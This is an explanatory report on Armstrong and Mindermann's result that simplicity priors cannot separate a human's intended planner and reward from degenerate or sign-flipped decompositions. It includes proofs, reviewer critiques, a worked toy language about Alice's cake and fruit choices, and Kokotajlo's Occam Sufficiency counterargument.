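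The indifferent planner is compatible with every reward function, not just the zero reward. The pair (p_π, R) has complexity at most K(π) + K(R) plus a constant, so it is short whenever R has a short program. A reward of 1 for each left press takes only a few characters to write, and so does a reward of 1 for each right press. The explanation that the button agent loves left and presses from habit is therefore nearly as short as any, and so is the explanation that it loves right and presses from habit. Among explanations of this kind, the prior favours whichever reward function has the shorter program, and it would favour the same one for any other agent.

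### The proof as published

Armstrong and Mindermann express the argument through six **basic operations** on planners, reward functions and policies.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner p | The pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | A reward function R | The pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
| f₄ | A pair (p, R) | The pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | A policy π | The indifferent planner p_π |
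| f₆ | A policy π | The reward function R_π |

They combine these into three longer operations, in which the steps run from right to left, and keep f₄ unchanged as a fourth:

F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃

F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃

F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃

F₄ = f₄

F₁ takes any pair compatible with π, applies the planner to the reward to get π, turns π into an indifferent planner, and attaches the zero reward, which gives (p_π, 0). Similarly, F₂ produces (p_g, R_π) and F₃ produces (−p_g, −R_π). Every compatible pair gives the same three results because f₃ keeps only the pair's policy. F₄ only negates the pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann use it in a separate argument about opposite rewards.

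The **F-complexity** of a language L is the most that any of the four operations can add to the length of a pair:

the maximum of K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R), over all pairs (p, R) and all four Fᵢ.

It can't be negative. Negating a pair twice gives back the original pair, so if F₄ shortens one pair, it lengthens the negated pair by the same amount.

A language is **c-reasonable** if its F-complexity is at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann count a pair as among those of lowest complexity if it is within the same c bits of the shortest.

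**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate decompositions of a policy π are among the lowest-complexity pairs compatible with π.

*Proof.* Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair. F₁ turns it into (p_π, 0) and adds at most c bits, so K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c. The same reasoning with F₂ and F₃ gives the same bound for the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions.

### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

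The proof is short because Proposition 7, on its own, does little more than restate the definition of a reasonable language. In such a language, turning any pair into a degenerate one adds at most c bits. Applying this to the simplest pair shows that the degenerate ones are at most c bits longer.

However, every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some finite c. The four operations are computable, so each has a program of some fixed length. Joining that program to a program for (p, R) gives a program for Fᵢ(p, R), and the added length does not depend on how complicated p and R are. Armstrong's original theorem does not use the notion of a reasonable language. It states that the degenerate pairs are either simpler than the intended pair or differ from it in complexity by a constant that does not depend on the intended pair. Calling a language reasonable adds only the assumption that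 this constant is small.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the assumption without relying on the conclusion, by going through the operations one by one. Attaching a zero reward is trivial, and f₃ only gives a planner the kind of input that planners take. In most computer languages, the greedy planner's search for the highest reward needs a loop, a reference to the reward function and a comparison with a stored value. A language that needed long code for such steps would be awkward for describing planners.

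The made-up language in which "0" encodes the intended decomposition is not c-reasonable for any small c, because turning that decomposition into a degenerate one would add an enormous number of bits. Excluding this language removes a case in which the conclusion is false, but its designer would have had to know the intended decomposition already.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that c be "intuitively low enough", without giving a figure or saying what it should be low compared with. The 624 bits of the longest Python wrapper are negligible beside a policy of a billion bits. But a difference of 624 bits between two explanations amounts to prior odds of about 10^188 to 1 in favour of the shorter.

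Proposition 7 therefore implies that the intended decomposition can be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate ones. Even a slightly shorter length would make it the more probable explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer and give separate arguments for this.

The proof also relies on a peculiarity of Kolmogorov complexity, that any computable transformation adds at most a fixed number of bits. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post when the Alignment Forum republished it, comments that the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation, the use of penalties to keep machine learning models simple. But he takes the proof as a hint that regularisation would fail too.

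### A reviewer's objection to the constant

The draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS had a different theorem in place of Proposition 7, and one of the reviewers objected to the constant in it. The theorem also appears in a preprint of the paper from 2017. It assumes a single constant C that meets several conditions at once:

- The planner that picks the best immediate action takes at most C bits, and so does the zero reward.
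- The indifferent planner and the reward function built from the policy each take less than C bits more than the policy.
- Joining a planner and a reward function into a pair adds at most C bits.
- Negating a pair adds at most C bits.

The anti-greedy decomposition needs C bits for its planner and C more for each of three further steps: building the reward function, joining it to the planner, and negating the pair. It therefore takes at most K(π) + 4C bits, and the other two decompositions take less.

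The draft resembles the published proof up to this point, but then uses a counting argument. Fewer than 2^(K(π) + 4C) programs are of that length or shorter. If a collection of compatible pairs includes the three degenerate ones and has more than 2^(K(π) + 4C + k) members, those three must be among the simplest 1/2^k of the collection.

This is a claim about rank, and a high rank in such a large collection means little. If K(π) + 4C is a million, the simplest 1/2^k of the collection contains more than 2^1,000,000 pairs, and the theorem does not show how much longer the degenerate pairs are than the shortest. The reviewer called the result "not very impressive" because the number of pairs grows exponentially with C, which could be large, and asked for upper bounds on C.

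The published proof avoids counting by including f₃, which recovers a policy from its pair, among the operations that must have short descriptions. The draft's theorem lacks this condition, so it sets no lower bound on the length of the other explanations. With f₃, Armstrong and Mindermann can compare the degenerate decompositions directly with the shortest pair, and each extra bit in the constant widens the possible gap between their lengths by only one bit.

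The same reviewer had a second complaint. The draft also claimed to prove that the intended decomposition is longer than all three degenerate ones. The proof relied on a function B, which records how far the immediate reward for the agent's action in each state falls short of the best available:

B(p, R)(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a).

In every state, B is 0 for the indifferent and greedy decompositions and −1 for the anti-greedy one. For a person with real biases and long-term plans, B should vary from state to state in a complicated way. The draft assumed that describing the policy together with this B takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. It also assumed that a program for a decomposition needs at most C extra bits to output both the policy and B. The intended decomposition therefore takes more than K(π) + 4C bits, just above the upper bound for the degenerate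 ones.

The reviewer found no support in the paper for the assumption about B and pointed out that this assumption becomes stronger as C grows. The coefficient 5 also looked contrived to the reviewer, because it is the number that makes the subtraction work. But the reviewer expected the central claim to hold and thought the informal argument made sense.

After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted their explanation of why B should be complex and raised the paper's score. The reviewer did not mention the missing bound on C in the update, but advised the authors to put more emphasis on the argument about simplicity, as the paper's main new contribution.

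In the published version, Armstrong and Mindermann removed B and the coefficient 5, and they conjectured rather than claimed that the intended decomposition is longer. They also replaced C with c, which is more clearly defined as a limit on how many bits any of the four operations can add to a pair, but they still gave no numerical bound for it.

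## Can simplicity tell a reward function from its opposite?

The three degenerate decompositions are easy to recognise, because their reward functions are either empty or built directly from the policy. An observer could reject them by hand and let the simplicity prior choose among the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result would still apply, because it does not depend on them. It starts with the intended decomposition, which people would accept as a fair account of the agent, and reverses every sign in it.

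### The negated account

The rule that turned the greedy planner into the anti-greedy one, −p(R) = p(−R), works for any planner, however complicated. If p and R produce the policy π, then so do −p and −R:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to a doughnut shop on the way. The intended explanation is that she values the café more than the doughnuts, and stopping early is a lapse. The negated explanation is that she wants the reverse of everything she seems to want and systematically fails to get it. She wants to avoid both places, the café most of all, yet she heads straight for it. By stopping for doughnuts, she ends up with the less bad of two bad meals.

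The negated account is as detailed as the original. Suppose the best policy would earn her 100 under R, the worst would earn −100, and she earns 80. Her regret is 20 under R. Under −R she earns −80 when she could have earned 100, so her regret is 180. The two regrets again add up to a fixed total, here 200, so each particular mistake in the first account has a counterpart in the second. An observer could exclude the degenerate decompositions by requiring an explanation to include particular mistakes, but the negated account also meets this requirement.

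A reviewer for NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) summarised the paper as allowing a planner that optimises the opposite of the true reward. This is slightly wrong, because an agent that optimised −R would behave differently. The negated planner scores badly under −R, so the behaviour stays the same.

Opposite rewards can explain the same action even when both explanations assume a rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

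We could tell these two explanations apart by watching a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards. A rational Alice who wanted Bob to win would not call if she knew her hand was better. If she did call, we could still say she wanted Bob to win, but only by assuming a planner that works against her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who infer what Alice wants this way already make many assumptions about other people. One of these must be that she is not trying to work against her own goals.

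### Proposition 8

**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, if (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), and the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits.

*Proof.* Negating a pair is one of the four operations that can add at most c bits in such a language, so K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Negating the result gives back the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c. Together,

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

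In Python, `lambda R: p(lambda s, a: -R(s, a))` negates a planner and `lambda s, a: -R(s, a)` negates a reward function. The two expressions total 55 characters, or 440 bits at eight bits per character, regardless of how long p and R are.

The proposition applies to every compatible pair, whatever its length, so it does not depend on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the intended decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. Even if the conjecture is false and the intended decomposition is the shortest of all, its negation is at most c bits longer. One of the paper's authors argued in an online debate about the conjecture that the negated pair defeats Occam's razor even if one ignores the rest of the dispute.

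### What a gap of a few bits does

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward function from its negative. Their proof shows only that the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits, not that they are equally complex. If c were 440, a simplicity prior could still favour one pair over the other by as much as 2^440 to 1, or about 10^132 to 1.

They do not work out what a machine would do with such a gap, but the calculation is short. Suppose the machine has narrowed the candidates to R and −R, and gives R a probability of w. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R, so its expected reward is

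wV − (1 − w)V = (2w − 1)V.

The factor 2w − 1 is the same for every policy and is positive when w is above one half. The machine therefore does best by maximising R if w is above one half, and by minimising R if w is below it. Minimising R is the worst thing the machine could do to a person who really wants R. If the pair containing R is k bits shorter than its negation, and these are the only two pairs, then w = 2^k / (2^k + 1).

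| Gap in favour of R | Probability w | Factor 2w − 1 | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.999 | 0.998 | Maximises R |
| 1 bit | 0.667 | 0.333 | Maximises R |
| 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 | Has no preference |
| −1 bit | 0.333 | −0.333 | Minimises R |
| −10 bits | 0.001 | −0.998 | Minimises R |

With a gap of one bit, the machine still assigns a probability of one third to being wrong, yet it acts exactly as if it were certain. It maximises expected reward, so its choice of policy depends only on the sign of the gap. A machine that tried to limit its worst-case regret would hedge, like the one that flipped a coin between two actions.

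An exact tie would not be safe either. If the machine gives each candidate reward function the same probability as its negative, every policy has an expected reward of zero, and the machine has no more guidance than the empty reward function would give it.

Further evidence from behaviour cannot correct a wrong sign, since both pairs predict the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could change the odds between that theory and Einstein's, but this hardly matters to a physicist, who can make the same predictions with either. The odds between R and −R are just as fixed, but here the choice matters, because a machine that has to act on one of them can do great good or great harm.

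Asking the person doesn't help, because her answer is another action that both accounts can explain. If she says she wants to go to the café, the intended account explains this as honesty. On the negated account, she wants the machine to keep her away from the café, and her answer works against what she wants, as her other actions do.

### How the language can set the sign

The greedy and anti-greedy decompositions are negatives of each other, and their Python programs show how easily the gap in length can change. The greedy planner uses `max` and the anti-greedy planner uses `min`, which are equally long. Their rewards are `int(pi(s) == a)` and `-int(pi(s) == a)`, so the anti-greedy program is longer by one minus sign. If that character takes eight bits, the simplicity prior favours the greedy decomposition by 256 to 1.

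The anti-greedy reward could instead be written as `int(pi(s) != a)`, which gives 0 for the action the agent takes and 1 for every other action. This adds 1 to every reward and leaves the preferences unchanged, but the two programs now have the same length, so the 256 to 1 advantage disappears. The program lengths are only upper bounds on the Kolmogorov complexities. Still, a difference in length that depends on how a programmer writes "not equal" is not evidence about what the agent wants.

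Requiring a reasonable language does not settle the sign. Take any c-reasonable language L in which the intended decomposition is shorter than its negation. Now define a mirror language, L′, which runs every program as L does but negates any planner-reward pair that the program outputs. The shortest program for a pair in L′ is then the shortest program for its negation in L:

K_L′(p, R) = K_L(−p, −R).

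In L′ the negated account is shorter, by exactly as many bits as the intended one was in L.

L′ also meets Armstrong and Mindermann's definition with the same c. Negating a pair leaves its policy unchanged, swaps the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions, and leaves the indifferent decomposition as it was. The four operations therefore have the same complexity in L′ as in L, with the greedy and anti-greedy ones swapped. A programmer used to either language could call the other artificial because it has a hidden minus sign.

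A commenter on Armstrong's work made a related point about hardware. One chess program searches for the move with the highest score, where a high score means a win. A second program negates the scores and searches for the lowest, so it plays the same moves. If the second program runs on a machine that uses the opposite convention for storing plus and minus signs, the same wires carry the same signals as when the first program runs on an ordinary machine. The commenter asked in what sense the difference between rational and anti-rational play is in the program at all.

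### Similar length or the same length?

Two participants in an online discussion of the paper disagreed about how much these near-ties matter. One of them estimated that if N decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the shortest is about 1/N, which is close to zero when N is large.

A critic of the paper replied that similar complexity is very different from the same complexity. The critic argued that anyone can add a needless complication to a good theory and get another of similar length, but a search for the shortest theory would not select the modified version, because the only way to get it is to modify the original. If such versions were a problem, the critic added, Occam's razor would fail in every field.

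N in the estimate can be large because an observer can reverse the sign of the reward for some outcomes and leave the others alone. Let g be a rule that does this. Applying g twice restores the original reward, so a planner that applies g and then p produces π from the altered reward g(R). A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gave an example that fits this pattern, in which a machine might conclude that people want heroin and that their failure to try it is a mistake. The machine's account of their other wants could stay the same.

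However, the 1/N figure assumes that each of the N decompositions is equally likely to be the shortest. Most partial reversals have to specify which outcomes they reverse. If this makes one 20 bits longer than the intended account, the prior odds against it are about a million to one. The critic's reply works well against these reversals, since each is the original with something added.

It works less well for full negation, which doesn't single out any outcomes. A programmer can replace `max` with `min` and `==` with `!=` without making the program longer, and neither version is a modified copy of the other. With only R and −R to compare, the 1/N estimate gives the intended account an even chance of being shorter. The mirror languages give this some support, because for every reasonable language that puts R first, another puts −R first. But this doesn't show that the two languages deserve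 equal weight.

The participant who gave the estimate accepted that it would not apply if the correct theory and the simplest theory were basically the same. This seemed plausible for the laws of physics, given unlimited data, but "flatly false" for planners and rewards. The same participant would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they do. If the brain did contain one, its shortest description might reveal the right sign. If it does not, R may be slightly simpler than its opposite only because maximising is easier to write than minimising in the chosen language. A programmer who chooses the language for that reason is already assuming that people do not work against their own wants.

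## What happens in a case small enough to count every explanation?

The general results leave open how many bits separate one explanation from another in a given language. In a very small language, one can list every explanation and calculate the odds exactly. The example here was invented for this report.

### Alice's language

Alice (a different person from the poker player) eats cake when she can see it and fruit when she can't. She could fetch a cake from the cupboard when none is in sight, but she never does. There are two states, cake visible and cake out of sight, and two actions, eating cake and eating fruit.

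The language has seven words, or tokens.

| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cake` | Eat cake, whatever the reward |
| `fruit` | Eat fruit, whatever the reward |
| `best` | Eat the food with the higher reward |
| `worst` | Eat the food with the lower reward |
| `if-visible` | Takes two planners, and uses the first when cake is visible and the second otherwise |
| `zero` | A reward of 0 for everything |
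| `match` | Takes a policy, and gives a reward of 1 for the food that policy picks and 0 for the other |

The first five tokens make planners. A reward function is either `zero` or `match` followed by a policy, and a policy uses only `cake`, `fruit` and `if-visible`, because it takes no reward as input. If both foods have the same reward, `best` and `worst` cannot rank them, so their output counts as undefined.

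Each token is 3 bits long. Three bits can encode eight tokens, one more than the language uses. Each token takes a fixed number of planners or policies after it, so it is always clear where an expression ends, as the simplicity prior requires.

This language is far from universal. It has no loops, no arithmetic and no instruction for applying a planner to a reward inside a program. The counts below therefore illustrate the theorems about degenerate and negated explanations but do not prove them.

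### Eleven explanations

A planner takes one token, or three if it starts with `if-visible`, which needs two planners after it. A reward function takes one token (`zero`), two (`match cake` or `match fruit`) or four (`match` with an `if-visible` policy). With a limit of five tokens, or 15 bits, these combine into 76 expressions. Fourteen of them produce no policy because they apply `best` or `worst` to the zero reward. Of the other 62, 20 make Alice always eat cake, 20 make her always eat fruit, 11 make her eat fruit when cake is visible and cake when it is not, and 11 produce her actual behaviour.

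| Bits | Planner | Reward | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | `if-visible cake fruit` | `zero` | Wants nothing and eats from habit |
| 15 | `if-visible cake best` | `match fruit` | Likes fruit, tempted by visible cake |
| 15 | `if-visible cake worst` | `match cake` | Likes cake and eats it on sight, but otherwise picks what she likes less |
| 15 | `if-visible cake fruit` | `match fruit` | Likes fruit, but eats from habit |
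| 15 | `if-visible cake fruit` | `match cake` | Likes cake, but eats from habit |
| 15 | `if-visible worst best` | `match fruit` | Likes fruit, but picks what she likes less when cake is visible |
| 15 | `if-visible best worst` | `match cake` | Likes cake, but picks what she likes less when cake is out of sight |
| 15 | `if-visible worst fruit` | `match fruit` | Likes fruit, picks what she likes less when cake is visible, and otherwise eats fruit from habit |
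| 15 | `if-visible best fruit` | `match cake` | Likes cake, holds back when it is out of sight |
| 15 | `best` | `match (if-visible cake fruit)` | Likes exactly what she does |
| 15 | `worst` | `match (if-visible fruit cake)` | Likes the opposite of what she does |

The first row and the last two are the three degenerate decompositions. The shortest explanation is that Alice wants nothing, and the others are all 3 bits longer. The simplicity prior therefore gives the shortest explanation a weight of 8 and each of the others a weight of 1, for a total of 18.

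Several explanations share a reward function. Adding up their weights gives the probability of that reward function, and these probabilities determine the reward a machine should expect from each food.

| Reward | Weight | Probability | Cake, when visible | Fruit, when cake is visible | Cake, when out of sight | Fruit, when cake is out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `zero` | 8 | 44.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
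| `match fruit` | 4 | 22.2% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `match cake` | 4 | 22.2% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `match` her policy | 1 | 5.6% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `match` the reverse policy | 1 | 5.6% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expected reward** | | | **5/18** | **5/18** | **5/18** | **5/18** |

Cake and fruit have the same expected reward in both states.

### Why the tie holds at every length

The tie would persist if the count went past 15 bits. In any expression for Alice's policy, we can swap `best` and `worst` throughout the planner, and `cake` and `fruit` inside `match`. Apart from adding 1 to every reward, this negates the account, so Alice eats the same food as before. The number of tokens also stays the same.

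From the second row on, the table of eleven explanations lists these mirror images next to each other. For example, the explanation in which Alice likes fruit but gives in to visible cake has the same length as the one in which she likes cake but picks fruit when no cake is in sight. The two rewards in each pair add up to 1 for each food in each state, so together they favour neither food, and neither does the zero reward. Each pair is a small case of the result about opposite rewards, except that here the gap between the two explanations is exactly zero bits.

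The longer explanations can all be counted too. Putting one `if-visible` inside another does nothing that a single one could not do, because both test the same thing, so there are only 16 different planners and five different rewards, however long the expressions become. Of the 80 combinations, 17 produce Alice's policy: the eleven above and six that need 21 bits. In those six, Alice likes exactly what she does, or likes the opposite, but acts at least partly from habit. These six also come in mirror-image pairs, and together they have about half of one per cent of the total weight.

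### What should a machine feed Alice?

To choose Alice's food, a machine needs only the expected rewards, not the full list of explanations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses this simplification for a machine that must act in a new environment after watching an expert. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest average regret over all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, where regret is how far the policy's total reward falls short of the best attainable total. The best total under each reward does not depend on what the machine does, and a policy's total is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so minimising the average regret is the same as maximising the total under the average reward.

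In Alice's case the average is the same whatever she eats, so every policy is equally good. Serving cake, serving fruit and copying her habits all have an expected value of 5/18 per meal. The machine would also have no reason to prefer hiding the cake to putting it on the table and leaving the choice to her.

Lazzati and Metelli describe two other approaches. One is to pick any reward that fits and plan for it, which they consider too optimistic. For Alice, this could mean fruit at every meal or cake at every meal, depending on which reward the machine picked. The other is to minimise the worst-case regret, which they consider potentially too cautious. The machine would then flip a coin at each meal and fall short of the best choice by half a point on average under every reward except `zero`.

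Their own method, which averages over the rewards that fit the behaviour, gives useful answers because they assume the machine is given a correct account of how the expert turns rewards into actions. In Alice's case, this would mean giving the machine the fact that her planner was `best`. Only one of the eleven explanations would then remain, and the machine would give her cake when cake is visible and fruit otherwise.

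### An eighth token

Most people would probably say Alice likes fruit but can't resist a cake in front of her. Suppose the language's designer agrees and uses the spare code for a new token, `tempted`, short for `if-visible cake best`. The pair `tempted` and `match fruit` now needs three tokens, or 9 bits instead of 15.

One other explanation becomes shorter, dropping from 21 bits to 15. In this pair, Alice likes exactly what she does, and `tempted` can replace `best` as her planner. The new token also gives longer ways to write some pairs that already have short programs, but these do not count. There are now twelve distinct decompositions of up to 15 bits: one with 9 bits, one with 12 and ten with 15. The first two have weights of 64 and 8, and the other ten have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 82. The account "likes fruit, tempted by visible cake" has a probability of 64/82, or 78 per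 cent.

Another designer might think that Alice loves cake but lets herself eat it only when someone has already put it out. This designer uses the spare code for `restrained`, short for `if-visible best fruit`. The pair `restrained` and `match cake` takes 9 bits, and the other lengths follow the same pattern. The account "likes cake, holds back when it is out of sight" now gets 78 per cent.

| Reward | Seven tokens | With `tempted` | With `restrained` |
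|---|---|---|---|
| `zero` | 44.4% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| `match fruit` | 22.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% |
| `match cake` | 22.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% |
| `match` her policy | 5.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| `match` the reverse policy | 5.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A machine that uses the first designer's language would serve fruit at every meal, and if Alice chose for herself, it would hide the cake. With the second designer's language, it would serve cake at every meal or leave a cake on the table. Alice's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the vocabulary of the two languages.

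Each new token breaks the tie because the language has no equally short word for its mirror image. The mirror image of `tempted` is `if-visible cake worst`, which still takes three tokens, so the account "likes fruit, tempted by visible cake" is 6 bits shorter than its negation.

These changes are small by Armstrong and Mindermann's standard for a reasonable language, which limits the number of bits needed to turn an explanation into a degenerate or negated one. If rewards that differ only by a constant count as the same, the limit is 3 bits for the seven-token language and 6 bits with either new token. Six bits is a trivial difference for a programming language, but it gives odds of 64 to 1.

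### Paying for the new word

A stricter rule would also count the bits needed to define a new token. Spelling out `tempted` takes three tokens, or 9 bits. An explanation that defines it and then uses it once needs at least 18 bits, more than the 15 needed without the new token. Under this rule, neither designer gains anything by defining a new token for Alice alone.

A definition could still shorten the total explanation if the machine observed many people, because it would need to be written only once. Suppose that n people all eat as Alice does. Explaining them all as tempted takes 9 bits for the definition and 9 for each person, or 9 + 9n in total. For two or more people, this is less than the 15n bits needed without it. But explaining them all as restrained also takes 9 + 9n bits.

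A token for `if-visible cake fruit`, Alice's whole habit, does better than both. With this token, the zero-reward explanation takes two tokens per person, so the total is 9 + 6n. For ten people that is 69 bits, compared with 99 for either of the other accounts. Observing more people like Alice therefore makes the zero-reward explanation more probable. If people with different habits shared a weakness for visible cake, a token for temptation might save more, but two foods and two states don't allow much variety of this kind.

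A reader suggested to Armstrong that simple examples could narrow the candidates, such as a person who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward takes at most one bit, but that so many wrong rewards remain that adding enough examples amounts to writing the intended reward by hand. The designer did much the same by adding the single word `tempted`.

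### Vocabularies in published models

The effect also appears in *Agents and Devices* (2018), which compares explanations of a system as an agent with a goal and as a device that follows a table, such as one that moves along the walls of a grid. In one version, a device's prior probability falls with its running time, but an agent can use the Bellman equation, a standard formula for planning ahead, without lowering its prior. *Agents and Devices* notes that everything may then look like an agent, and suggests counting the length of the agent's goal twice to compensate. In the language with `tempted`, this would add 6 bits for `match fruit`, raising the tempted account from 9 bits to 15. If the zero-reward account counts as a device, it stays at 12 bits and the prior favours it again.

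The standard prior in inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before the expert has done anything.

The model behind the simulated restaurant-goers that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow is a realistic counterpart to `tempted`. It comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), in which some agents divide the value of a meal d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. This kind of discounting makes people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

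In one test, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. If inconsistent agents are excluded as possible explanations, the same method infers a preference for doughnuts and treats one of the three trips as noise. The model's priors are uniform, not based on program length, but here too the conclusion depends on whether the model can represent temptation.

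There is some evidence that people share this vocabulary. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two trips that suggested an agent preferred the café. They then showed a trip in which the agent either headed for the café and ended up eating doughnuts, or took a longer route around the doughnut shop. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation in the first case and avoided it in the second.

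The model has no counterpart to `worst`. Its noise parameter sets how reliably the agents choose the option they value more, from 0 (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). A negative value would describe an agent that tends to choose what it values less, but the model does not allow one.

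## Is the explanation people would accept longer than the shortest one?

Most people would accept the explanation that Alice likes fruit but gives in to visible cake. In the seven-token language, this explanation was 3 bits longer than the shortest one, but it became the shortest once the language had a word for temptation. Nobody can count the bits this way for a real person. Proposition 7 does not settle the question either, because it only puts the degenerate decompositions within c bits of the shortest pair, which could still be the intended one.

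Armstrong and Mindermann think the explanation people would accept is longer than the shortest one. Their Conjecture 9 states that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of the intended decomposition is "not close to minimal" among the compatible pairs. They describe their arguments for the conjecture as "mostly qualitative" because they have no formal definition of the intended decomposition. They add that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem, since a machine could then search for the pair that fits it best.

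### Biases, disagreements and failed searches

One argument starts from how detailed human errors are. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a decomposition also has to specify how far each number moves this particular person's bid, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

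Armstrong and Mindermann measure such errors by regret, which they calculate from every state onwards, not only from the starting state. The intended decomposition determines the regret in each state, so they conclude that the decomposition contains a large amount of numerical information about bias. People can't write this information down, though they judge each other's mistakes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which feel simple to those who have them but are very hard to program.

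They next argue that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Joan Miller (1984) found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviours, which she traced to different cultural ideas of what a person is. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) found disagreement over the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In its usual form, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice removes the 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options, leaving an 11 per cent chance of $1 million against a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain million first and the $5 million gamble second. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice, because removing the same chance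 from both options should not change which one a person prefers.

Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which behaviour was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig (1983) found that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a decomposition also contains information about whoever made it, such as their culture, their personality and how someone put the question to them, none of which is in the policy of the person under study.

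The remaining argument is that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, although thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years. Economists have the most explicit rule, revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want. If we apply it too strictly, it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this and similar proposals underdefined and disputed. They treat the long failure to find a simple rule as a sign of difficulty, but say it is not a proof.

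### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that similar complexity is not the same complexity, replied that this evidence fits the opposite conclusion equally well, namely that the intended decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy. He calls this the **Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis**.

If the hypothesis is true, the degenerate decompositions are not a problem. Each of them contains a program for the policy, and the shortest such program would compute the intended planner and reward, then apply the planner to the reward. A search through all programs in order of length would therefore find the intended pair first and the degenerate ones slightly later.

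Kokotajlo accepts that human biases are complicated. But a large, messy neural network produces human behaviour in a very varied world, so any program for that behaviour should be long. The conjecture holds only if the intended decomposition is long compared with the shortest program that generates the policy. A long list of biases shows that the decomposition is long, but not how it compares with that program.

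He also accepts that the intended decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, but denies that this makes it more complex. He argues that every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy itself. His example is a long row of nines, which can be described by a phrase shorter than the number, even though the phrase also shows how to spell the word for the number's parts. Armstrong objected that this compares the wording of two descriptions, whereas his own argument compares only the functions p and R that a program produces.

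On the failed search, Kokotajlo points out that physicists have not finished theirs either. They do not go through all possible laws in order of length, but many people believe that such a search would find the true laws if anyone could carry it out.

This last reply is stronger than it may look. "Find the shortest decomposition of this policy" is a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, and according to the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, it works. No philosopher or economist has applied it, because nobody has a complete human policy and no general method finds shortest programs. The failure of the rules that people could try is therefore only weak evidence that this one would fail.

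### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's broader objection is that the argument proves too much. A physical theory combines initial conditions C with laws L, and together they generate the history of the world, E:

L(C) = E.

This has the same form as p(R) = π and the same empty solutions. The initial conditions could be a void, with a law that lists everything that happens, or they could contain the whole history, with a law that does nothing. Both solutions can use the shortest program for E, so both are almost as short as any theory can be. The true theory is also complicated, physicists have not completed it, and it contains information that E lacks. Kokotajlo argues that if these facts showed that we cannot use simplicity to find what humans want, they would also show that we cannot use it to find the laws of nature.

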